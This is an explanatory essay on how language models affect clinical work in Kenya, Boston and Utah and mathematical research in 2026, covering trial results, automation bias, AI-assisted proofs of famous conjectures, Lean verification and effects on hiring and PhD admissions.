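The largest studies of a language model in everyday care come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who study for three years, complete a one-year supervised internship, and then diagnose and prescribe independently. Penda's software, AI Consult, sends their notes to a language model during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must read a red alert before they continue, but they can ignore the advice.

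*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without decision-support software powered by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the software. When Penda, which runs the clinics, later telephoned patients, 3.8% of those in the software group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the researchers worked for OpenAI.

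*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, more rigorous test that randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without the software and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the software group and 2.0% of those in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the software, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

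The software improved the notes, and reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. The model cost about four cents per patient. But few patients in primary care fail treatment, whatever the clinician does. The researchers report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions. The results therefore suggest that a large benefit to patients is unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one.

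*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 trial of Google's diagnostic system, AMIE, with real patients at a Boston clinic. Before an urgent appointment, 100 adults described their symptoms to AMIE in a text chat. Doctors watched the chats in case of danger and never had to stop one. For the 98 patients who then saw a clinician, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Doctors who compared AMIE's plans with those of the clinic's staff, without knowing which were which, rated the two about equal on diagnosis and safety but preferred the staff's treatment plans for practicality and cost.

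This study had no comparison group. The staff could read AMIE's chat before the visit, so their diagnoses were not independent of it. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis. The study also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints.

### How a doctor can make a better model worse

Suppose a model gives the right answer in a share m of cases. When it is right, the doctor ends up with the right answer in a share a of those cases. When it is wrong, the doctor corrects it in a share r. Together they are right in

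m × a + (1 − m) × r

of all cases. They beat the model only if the mistakes that the doctor corrects outnumber the right answers that the doctor spoils:

(1 − m) × r > m × (1 − a)

If a model is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a doctor corrects half of its ten mistakes, the doctor must change fewer than five of the 90 right answers to wrong ones, or fewer than one in 18, to improve on the model's accuracy. If the model is right in 99 cases out of 100, the same doctor must spoil fewer than about one right answer in 200. As the model improves, a doctor who reviews every answer has to be more careful to improve on its accuracy.

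Doctors often fail to follow good advice from AI. In Kenya, experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice from AI Consult's red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these visits and partly in 57%. The experts thought the clinician's decision to follow or disregard the advice was justified in 28%. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment also gave the AI too little weight. *Healthcare Is AI's Hardest Test* (Warr, 2026) reports that the cardiologist Eric Topol knows of five studies in which AI alone did better than doctors using AI. Topol still expects doctors using AI to do better than AI alone, but he is less confident than he was in 2019.

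Doctors also fail to correct the model's mistakes, a tendency called automation bias. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to make the right decision, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

Both errors can occur in the same clinics. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 Penda visits from 2024, when clinicians had to ask for the software's advice. In 62% of visits, they changed nothing in their notes after reading it. The advice was potentially harmful in 115 visits, and clinicians adopted at least some of the harmful advice in 67 of them. Good advice led clinicians to remove or reduce a risk in their original notes in 118 visits, only about a fifth of the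 visits in which those notes contained a risk. The reviewers found no patient injured by the harmful advice.

When a hospital urges its doctors to trust the model, they keep more of its right answers but may catch fewer of its mistakes. If the model is accurate, this usually improves diagnoses on average, because the model is right far more often than it is wrong. It also leaves doctors with less and less of the diagnosis to do.

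### Whether training helps

Goh and colleagues suggested that doctors might have done better with practice in prompting, or giving a model useful instructions. The researchers had written their own prompt carefully, but the doctors got no training. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, nobody has tested this explanation directly.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compares the trials so far and concludes that doctors may gain more from a model when they have had training in AI or when the software is built for collaboration. In the Korom study, the software's effect grew after Penda began to encourage and coach its clinicians to use it. The share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the software, so they seem to have learned to avoid the errors that set it off. *From Tool to Teammate*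 describes a randomized trial of a version of GPT-4 that researchers set up to work through a case with the doctor, because they suspected that the ordinary chatbot was poorly suited to collaboration.

In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists assessed real patients' records with or without the language model AMIE. Specialists preferred the assessments made with AMIE, which contained fewer serious errors. Warr reports that 6.5% of AMIE's responses contained serious fabrications, but that it corrected itself when the cardiologist asked whether it was sure.

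Training seems to protect less well against bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a trial in which doctors who had completed a course in AI were still misled by a model's mistakes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing the model's reasons doesn't reliably help either, and sometimes makes people trust a wrong answer more.

The largest gain was among medical students, who knew the least. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial of 68 students. Students with a model chose the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without one. Students with the model also did better than the model alone. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with the model were right, and none of the others were.

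### What is left to the doctor

A model that works through text can't feel an abdomen, listen to a chest or take a tissue sample, so it depends on somebody to do these things and describe the results. It can't set a bone either. Doctors in procedural specialties therefore keep the hardest part of their work even if a model makes every diagnosis.

The doctor's role in taking the patient's history looks less secure. In a Chinese trial with 2,069 patients, a chatbot called PreA asked about symptoms and wrote a report before the patient saw a specialist, according to the review *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*. Consultations fell from 4.41 to 3.14 minutes on average, so a specialist could see about 40% more patients in an hour. Patients also found communication with the doctor easier and rated the doctor as more attentive. The chatbot seems to have complemented these specialists,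 who still had queues of patients to see. The effect on their employment would depend on how many more patients came.

Following a patient over time may also be open to automation. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, AMIE's plans were no worse than those of primary care doctors over several simulated visits.

The Boston clinic's doctors did better on practicality and cost. A good plan depends on what a patient will tolerate and can afford, and on what the clinic can arrange. Doctors who know the patient and the clinic have an advantage there, though a newer model with access to the same information might reduce that advantage. Topol thinks patients will always want to look at a person who cares about them. Geoffrey Hinton told Warr that AI can have real empathy, but admitted that at the end of his own life he might think it was faking.

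Someone also has to take responsibility for the decision. A doctor who signed whatever the model recommended would be legally responsible, but the signature would do little for the patient unless the doctor could tell when the model was wrong.

### Nurses, clinical officers and patients with a model

*Artificial Intelligence, the Evolution of the Healthcare Value Chain* (Dranove and Garthwaite, 2022) describes the doctor as the "captain of the team", who gathers information, makes the diagnosis and directs the treatment. Dranove and Garthwaite argue that if software makes the diagnosis from physical data such as scans and blood samples, doctors could lose much of their work to nurse practitioners, who train for less time and cost less. If someone must still draw information out of the patient, that skill becomes more valuable, but the person who has it need not be a doctor.

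If language models take over diagnosis, Autor and Thompson's rule predicts lower pay for general practitioners. Diagnosis is the expert task in general practice, and much of the rest, such as measuring blood pressure or explaining a treatment, takes less training. Surgeons would still have operations to perform. American family doctors earned about $250,000 a year in 2017, compared with nearly $500,000 for surgeons, according to Dranove and Garthwaite. None of the trials measured pay or jobs, so the prediction is still untested.

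Kenya is an example of what such a division of work could look like, although the cause there is a shortage of doctors. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in rich countries, so clinical officers already do what a family doctor does elsewhere. The randomized trial compared clinical officers with and without a model. It did not compare them with doctors, so it can't show that a clinical officer with a model is as good as a doctor.

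Utah has gone further by removing the clinician from a small task. In January 2026 it began a trial that lets residents renew prescriptions through an AI chatbot called Doctronic. It was the first state to allow this without a doctor, according to Constantin (2026) in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*. State officials waived the laws that reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

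In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Perrone (2026) reported in July that doctors were still reviewing every order in the first phase of Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals, and that the company expected to move to fully automatic renewals soon. Eleven members of the state's medical licensing board had asked Utah in March to halt the programme, because renewed drugs can have side effects or interact with others. The board's head had learned of the launch from the news. The five AI specialists who oversee the programme are not doctors. Renewing a prescription is easier than writing the first one, since a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug.

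American doctors have successfully opposed decision-making algorithms before. Dranove and Garthwaite describe how insurers in the 1980s and 1990s had nurses enter patients' details into software that decided whether to pay for hospital treatment. Doctors complained that it ignored what they knew about their patients, politicians sided with the doctors, and by the early 2000s insurers used such guidelines only as advice. But insurers had used that software to deny patients treatment they wanted, whereas patients may support a chatbot that saves them a trip to the doctor.

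Patients can also consult a model without going through a clinic. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarizes a study in which people who used an AI symptom checker were less uncertain afterwards and used health services more appropriately. But in early 2026 Topol described to Warr a test in which ChatGPT gave the wrong advice on how urgently to seek care more than half the time, and told patients who needed the emergency room to stay at home.

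Hinton expects no shortage of work. If each healthcare worker could do ten times as much, he told Warr, "we'd just all get ten times as much healthcare". That corresponds to an elasticity of 1 in the earlier arithmetic, so total hours of work would stay the same. But Hinton was talking about healthcare workers in general, and the extra work may not go to doctors. Nurses using a language model could gain most of it, as cardiologists did when angioplasty spread.

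### What medical schools have changed

More than 80% of American doctors used AI at work in 2026, over twice the share in 2023, according to a survey that AAMCNews cites. Youngjin Cho, who teaches at the University of Georgia's medical school, has noticed over the past two years that students with a question go straight to ChatGPT, Google's AI summaries or OpenEvidence, an AI reference tool for doctors. Fares Alahdab of the University of Missouri worries about never-skilling and sees his own students starting to trust AI too much.

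The review *Large language models in emergency medicine education* finds the same tension in training. Structured help from a model can immediately improve trainees' diagnoses, but its convenience may discourage them from forming their own ideas about what is wrong. The students in the rheumatology trial had a model throughout, so their high score doesn't show what they could do without one.

Schools have responded mainly by having students think before they consult AI. Cho advises using one's own brain first, checking with AI second, and learning to criticize what it produces. Missouri set up a committee to rework its curriculum, and students there might be asked to identify which parts of a model's answer are accurate and which are made up. Rohini Ganjoo of George Washington University sometimes has students solve problems in class with their laptops closed.

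AAMCNews describes changes to lessons and assignments, but none to the licensing examination. That examination no longer distinguishes doctors from machines. In 2025, OpenEvidence's makers announced that their tool had scored 100% on it. Yet in a pilot study published that December, the tool answered only about a third of complex and subspecialty questions correctly, so a perfect score is weak evidence that a model can handle hard cases. Schools also test students with actors who play patients. In text-chat versions of that test, AMIE has matched and sometimes outperformed primary care doctors, although a chat leaves out the physical examination.

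Ganjoo expects the valuable doctors of the future to be those who can challenge an AI's answer and override it when necessary. An exam of that skill would have to include both right and wrong answers from a model, and count how many wrong answers the student caught and how many right ones the student rejected.

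## Mathematics: which parts of the work AI now does

The questions, definitions and proofs in mathematical research are all text, so a language model can attempt any of them. In medicine, when a model makes the diagnosis, somebody still has to do the physical work of examining the patient and carrying out the treatment.

### What a research mathematician does

Research starts with choosing a question. A good question has to be within reach, and its answer has to lead to further mathematics. The mathematician may then need new definitions, because the right concept can make a hard problem manageable. The next step is to look for a proof, an argument that leaves no room for exceptions. Other mathematicians check the proof, and its author explains it in papers and talks. Most mathematicians also teach. The mathematician Matt Baker points out in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future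 of research in mathematics* that many universities employ mathematicians mainly because so many undergraduates take mathematics courses.

Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, who won a Fields Medal in 2006, divides problem solving into stages. The first three are finding a proof, verifying it, and explaining it well enough for others to follow. If other mathematicians value the result, they use it in their own work, and eventually it reaches the textbooks. Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026 that AI was already good at finding and verifying proofs, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*.

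### Earlier tools and the tasks they took

Machines took over arithmetic first. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living, working out things like astronomical tables or the paths of artillery shells. Electronic machines ended that occupation within a few decades. A few human computers moved to the new machines, including six whom the US Army picked from its own staff to program ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. Research mathematicians lost little, since few of them had earned their living by arithmetic.

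Computer algebra software, which rearranges formulas, took over long symbolic calculations. In the nineteenth century, the French astronomer Charles-Eugène Delaunay spent about 20 years working out a formula for the moon's position by hand. In 1970, three researchers repeated the work on a computer in about 20 hours. Such calculations took skill, but mathematicians did them as steps toward other results and were mostly glad to be rid of them.

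In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their argument reduced all possible maps to nearly 2,000 arrangements, which the computer then checked. Many mathematicians disliked the proof because nobody could follow every case and the cases gave little idea of why four colours are enough. Mathematicians have made the same complaint about AI proofs in 2026.

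Programs such as Lean then took over checking proofs. Mathematicians used such programs to verify proofs of the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal balls, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, and since 2017 volunteers have built Mathlib, a shared library of checked mathematics that now has more than a million lines (Huxiu, a Chinese news site, 2026). Before AI could write Lean, the tool created more work than it removed, because people had to translate each proof into its language by hand.

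Mathematicians still had to find the argument themselves through all these changes, so this history, like that of scanners, was never good evidence about the effects of a machine that finds proofs.

### The record of 2026

| Date in 2026 | Problem | Posed in | Who or what solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | First Proof, a set of ten research questions | 2026 | AI systems solved some of them |
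| By early May | Erdős Problem 1196 | 1960s | A 23-year-old using ChatGPT |
| May | Unit distance conjecture (false) | 1946 | An internal OpenAI model |
| July | Jacobian conjecture (false in three or more dimensions) | 1939 | Anthropic's model Fable found the counterexample |
| About the start of September | Fermat's Last Theorem, rewritten in Lean | 1637 | AI, reportedly in 11 days |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes problem | 2000, as a prize problem | An internal OpenAI model |
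| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | Levent Alpöge and Claude |
| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP | 1979 | An internal Claude model, then OpenAI's |

The mathematicians who set the First Proof test had answered its ten questions but not published the answers, so no model could have looked them up. Tao called the response chaotic because people submitted more plausible solutions than experts or software could readily assess.

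Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, many of them minor. In just over 80 minutes, a young ChatGPT user solved one that had been open for 60 years, according to the Simons Foundation's *AI Will Be Top of Mind at ICM, Math's Biggest Conference* (2026). The unit distance conjecture, among his best known, concerns how many pairs in a set of points on a flat sheet can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points, but OpenAI's model found arrangements with more pairs than that.

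The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial formulas that turn one set of numbers into another. A simple test shows whether such a formula can be undone close to any given point, and mathematicians had thought that any formula that passed could be undone everywhere. The counterexample passes the test but can't be undone. Tao observed that it is extremely quick to verify and that nobody was likely to have found it by brute force.

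In August OpenAI published ten more results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a proof that Lean could check (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026, *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*). AI then formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the result was not new, but formalizing it had looked likely to take years. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had started on it in 2024 with five years of funding.

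The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow can break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed at some point. OpenAI's model proved in 166 pages that it can. People had done much of the groundwork. In 2013 the mathematicians Hou and Luo used a computer to simulate a scenario in which a simpler set of fluid equations might break down, as Quanta Magazine describes. Baker complains that much of the news coverage left out Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who contributed key ideas. Rumours circulated about where the proof had come from, and OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

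VP ≠ VNP is about two ways of turning a square table of numbers into one number. For the *determinant*, you pick one number from each row without using any column twice, multiply your picks, and combine the products from every possible set of picks, adding some and subtracting others. For the *permanent*, you add all the products. The table with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9 has a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450 (Gil, *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, 2026). The determinant has a shortcut that stays quick for large tables. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that the permanent has no such shortcut if you may only add and multiply (Naru News, *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture*, 2026), and he was right.

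People did very little of the work on this last proof. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that an internal Claude model found the result and wrote the 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean, and that Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. OpenAI released its own proof about four hours later. Zhang (2026), in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps.

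### What Alpöge and Claude each did

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers thin out. A prime, such as 7 or 13, is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Nobody has a simple rule for where the next prime will fall, but mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many there are up to any point. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula's estimate is 38,263 too high. The hypothesis implies that the error never gets much bigger than the square root of the number you are counting to. For a trillion, the error would be at most about 1.1 million.

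Mathematicians had already proved a similar statement in a setting where polynomials, expressions such as x² + 3x + 1, take the place of whole numbers. One proof uses a 1969 method of Sergei Stepanov's to show that an equation can't have too many solutions. You build a helper polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution, as (x − 2)² has at x = 2. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every solution, there can be at most 100 solutions. More repeats at each solution would lower that limit for the same degree.

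Whole numbers have no obvious version of a repeated zero. You find a repeated zero in a polynomial by differentiating the polynomial, which means calculating its rate of change, and a fixed number such as 17 has no rate of change.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude got past this. They had a simplified problem in which two different ideas worked together, and Alpöge steered the work to a similar setting in number theory. There they considered applying many *theta lifts* in a row. A theta lift is an operation that turns one highly symmetrical kind of function into another. Claude suggested using √X lifts to study the primes up to X, with each lift doing the job of one repeat of a zero. For the primes up to a million, that makes a thousand lifts.

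Alpöge says this is one of tens of examples, and writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November, so the decisive work took six weeks.

Alpöge chose the direction and saw which setting resembled the simple one, which took expertise. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that he is a number theorist who has been a junior fellow at Harvard. Most people with access to the same model would not have known where to point it. But the account is Alpöge's own, and nobody has tested whether Claude would have found the setting without him. The VP ≠ VNP proof three days later makes it hard to argue that such guidance is always necessary.

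### How mathematicians checked the proof

Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. A day later, the volunteers who maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, announced that they had "full confidence" in it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes their checks. Dozens of people ran the code and got the same exported proof. Two separate tools compared the theorem Alpöge had proved with the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib and found them identical. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

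Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, so people had to, and they had done so in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that wrote the hypothesis in Lean's language. Number theorists had vetted the wording.

AI now also helps check proofs written without it. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a draft in which Alessandro Maria Masullo attempted the same problem without AI. Within hours, readers using several AI models had reported issues in it, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

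No person understands the whole of Alpöge's proof. He has since admitted that the 250,000-page figure for a written version was a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages (Landymore 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). He also bets that most of it will turn out to be unnecessary.

### Assurances that lasted only months

*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, April 2026) describes how a team tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems in 2025. The system slightly improved the best known answer to 23 of them. One of the researchers said that an expert could have matched any one of these results with a few months' work. The unit distance conjecture, which experts had failed to settle for 80 years, was resolved in May 2026.

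On 10 August Anthropic announced that an unreleased Claude model had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed (*Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026)). The hypothesis is that the important zeros of Riemann's zeta function, an infinite set of points, all lie on one line. The model had raised the proven share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago", and Alpöge and Claude finished their proof 14 weeks later.

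The forecasters did no better. In July the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus put the proof in the 2040s, and just before the announcement the forecast was still 2035. Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters rarely update their numbers, so their true expectation was probably somewhat earlier. Somebody also asked Claude for the chance of a proof within 40 days. Its answer was 0.05%, with a note that anything above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated.

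Tao also changed his assessment during the year. In March he saw AI getting dramatically better in some directions but remaining unreliable in others, according to OpenAI (2026), which hosted his talk. Around then he also said he still did the core of his mathematics with pen and paper (The Decoder). By September he was one of 25 Fields medallists who accepted that AI could solve major open problems in many fields.

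None of the limits above lasted four months, so what AI can't yet prove is a weak basis for the value of mathematicians. The evidence so far favors Jacob Tsimerman's view that AI would overtake professionals very soon.

### More proofs than people can read

Tao describes the change as a move from proof scarcity to *proof abundance*. His essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) assumes that AI will soon do a fair share of mathematical tasks. In that case, he argues, AI will produce proofs faster than anyone can verify them, and verified proofs faster than anyone can write them up readably. Even the correct and readable proofs will be more than the volunteers who referee for journals can handle, and the published results will then be too many for mathematicians to work into definitive form. Journals, prizes and hiring rules all date from a time when proofs were scarce.

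A website that tracks Erdős's problems used to have one or two claimed solutions awaiting assessment at a time. After the success with Problem 1196, Tao counted nearly twenty.

Tao's first bottleneck has eased faster than the rest. Volunteers checked 17 million lines of Lean in a day. Kallel and El Louadi argue that easier checking shifts the burden to other parts of the work. A program can confirm that each step follows, but a qualified person still has to decide whether the formal statement matches the original question and whether the answer matters, and more computing power does not increase the number of people who can do that.

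Radiologists have faced a similar surge, since the number of scans has grown faster than their profession. But a patient is waiting for the result of every scan, so a hospital has to find somebody to read it. Nobody has to read a proof, so if mathematicians fall behind, the extra proofs may go unread without creating any work for them.

AI-written proofs also seem to take more work to understand than human ones. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) measured how much space formal proofs save by proving a step once and reusing it. The human-built proofs in Mathlib achieved 73% of the possible saving, while AI-written proofs achieved 31%. Some of the gap comes from the automated shortcuts that provers call on, and among proofs without those, the figures were 86% and 55%. Reusable steps are often what other mathematicians take away from a proof, so a proof with few of them is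 harder to learn from.

*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared which earlier results AI and human proofs draw on. Proofs from different AI runs resembled each other almost twice as much as they resembled the human proofs, and AI and human proofs were more likely to differ on theorems with more complex proofs. A new proof of a known theorem may teach mathematicians something, but someone has to work out what that is.

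### Was proving the expert task?

The medallists published their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), on 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement. They argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. In the past, whoever solved a famous problem had almost certainly found new ideas, and other mathematicians would spend years simplifying those ideas until a student could learn them from a textbook. A company that solves famous problems to show off its models can get the answer and skip all of that. The medallists also complain of rushed announcements that leave no time to write up the work properly or credit earlier work. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week.

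A few others have gone further. Collas's *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that what machines now produce was always the residue of mathematical work, and that the profession mistook it for the product long before AI. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that nobody can take responsibility for a proof that nobody understands, and doubts that any mathematician can be fully certain the proof is correct. The independent checks largely answer the doubt about correctness but don't address the objection about responsibility.

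Proving theorems was an expert task by Autor and Thompson's definition, because hardly anybody could prove a new one without long training. A proof was also a sign of understanding, since for centuries nobody could produce one without it. Baker argues that hiring and prize committees have treated publication in a prestigious journal as a sign of good mathematics, and good mathematics as a sign of an able mathematician, and that AI makes the second inference unreliable. Hospitals have the same difficulty with colonoscopy software, because a doctor's results with the tool don't reveal the doctor's own skill.

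The medallists are right about what most mathematicians value, but their argument gives mathematicians less protection than it seems to. Universities and prize committees have mostly rewarded proofs, including the medallists' own, as a stand-in for understanding. Employers may not pay as much for understanding once they have to judge it directly. AI may also be good at explaining. Baker already uses it to understand ideas that interest him, and calls it tremendously useful for that.

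Human experts have shown they can still extract the ideas from an AI proof. In October, AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that puts a looser limit on the error in estimating the number of primes. Mathematicians then unpacked the argument, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), and one of them called the implications "staggering". It is unclear whether they can do the same for a 60,000-page proof.

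Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians have revised what counts as understanding before. They accepted the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, even though it took decades and is spread over thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. The comparison is fair about length but weaker on understanding, because people wrote the classification, and each part had at least one person who could explain it.

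### Whether AI will also choose the questions

If AI takes over proving, mathematicians could still choose the questions and build the theories. In March, Tao expected choosing the right problem, designing the workflow and checking the result to become the scarce skills. Yu Deng similarly hopes that people will supply the theories and AI will supply the details.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, has given up on proving theorems and doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove one again. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that after the Navier–Stokes announcement he wrote that human mathematicians were "forevermore dethroned as the main theorem-proving entities on planet earth".

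Baker's prediction is broader. He expects AI to be as creative as the most creative mathematicians fairly soon, and probably more so, and he thinks the evidence is decisively against human ingenuity being special. If he is right, AI will also take over asking good questions and inventing theories, only later. People would keep a role for a while as "facilitators and curators" of mathematics, and some would run AI systems much as scientists run a laboratory. He also expects good teaching and clear explanation to count for more, and skill in research alone not to be enough.

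Baker reassures his colleagues that he has dozens of problems in his notebooks that the public models can't solve, and that he could easily come up with harder ones. He adds that even the best AI will fail to solve some problems, which he relates to a theorem of Kurt Gödel's. That is true but of little help to mathematicians. Gödel showed that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and a mathematician working from the same rules can't prove them either.

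The 2026 record can't settle who is right about questions. People posed every problem in it, most of them decades before anyone built a language model. The companies chose famous problems because everybody could see when one was solved. No comparable test exists for a good question or a fruitful definition, and mathematicians usually recognize one years later, when others have built on it. Claude's choice of √X links was at least a step toward posing its own questions, because Alpöge had only led it to the point where the question arose and no one had asked it that question.

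## Mathematicians' jobs, hiring and training since AI could write proofs

Universities employ most research mathematicians and do not pay them per theorem. The effect of AI on these jobs therefore depends on why universities employ mathematicians and where the money for their salaries comes from.

### Who pays mathematicians

Many universities employ mathematicians mainly to teach. Some of the students are taking mathematics degrees, but Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University, in *Mathematicians in the age of AI*, puts more emphasis on service courses, which mathematicians teach to students of engineering, business, computer science and other subjects. Mathematics departments benefit because industry and government support those subjects well.

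Service courses also help pay for training. D'Agostino (2026) explains in *It Is a Small Math Program* that PhD students teach crowded introductory classes in many American departments. This gives the department cheap instructors and helps fund the students' stipends. If service courses shrank, departments could afford fewer PhD students as well as fewer professors.

Government grants pay for some mathematics research, in the United States mostly through the National Science Foundation. Donors have also given universities endowments that generally can be spent only on academic mathematics, according to *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026). Companies hire many people with mathematics doctorates. Koberda and Kontorovich point out that even before AI, the vast majority of people with these doctorates never became tenured professors, and that those who left academia often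 earned much more than professors do.

Universities still have reason to teach calculus even though AI can prove theorems. But they have mostly hired mathematicians based on the theorems candidates have proved, so AI has disrupted hiring sooner than it has reduced funding for mathematicians.

### PhD places in 2025 and 2026

American universities have been taking fewer new graduate students.

| | Period | Change |
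|---|---|---|
| New full-time graduate students in science, engineering and health | 2024 to 2025 | −10% |
| PhD admissions at 55 research universities, all subjects | 2025 to 2026 | −15% |
| PhD applications from domestic students, all subjects | 2025 to 2026 | +3% |
| PhD applications from international students, all subjects | 2025 to 2026 | −21% |

The 10% fall comes from an NSF survey that Quinn (2026) describes in *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year*. The Association of American Universities published the 15% fall in July, according to a Chinese news report, 封面新闻's *“感到震惊”，顶尖名校宣布暂停数学博士招生* (2026). The application figures come from survey data that LaChance (2026) quotes in a conservative blog post, *Ph.D. Admissions Down 15% Over Past Year Amid Drop in International Applications*.

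These figures combine many subjects, so they can't show whether mathematics did better or worse than the others. They also come too early to measure the effect of AI proofs. Students who started in autumn 2025 had applied about a year before any AI system solved a First Proof question. Most of those who started in autumn 2026 would have had their offers by April, before AI settled the unit distance conjecture in May.

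Applications from foreign students fell while applications from Americans rose, and universities admitted fewer people overall. Fear of AI should put off both groups, so a shortage of money or of foreign students is a more likely cause than a loss of interest. Falling international enrolment also explains most of the 2025 drop in new science PhD students, according to MATR's *As Universities Cut Back Research New Ph.D. Enrollment in the Sciences Dropped* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* story. Uncertainty about federal funding is shrinking PhD programmes at the University of Virginia, according to The Cavalier Daily's *Federal funding uncertainty sparks fewer admissions to University doctoral programs* (2026). However, the University of Arizona expected to admit 1% more PhD students for autumn 2026, Sannappanavar (2026) reports in *U of A reports 1% increase in Ph.D. admissions amid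 nationwide decline*.

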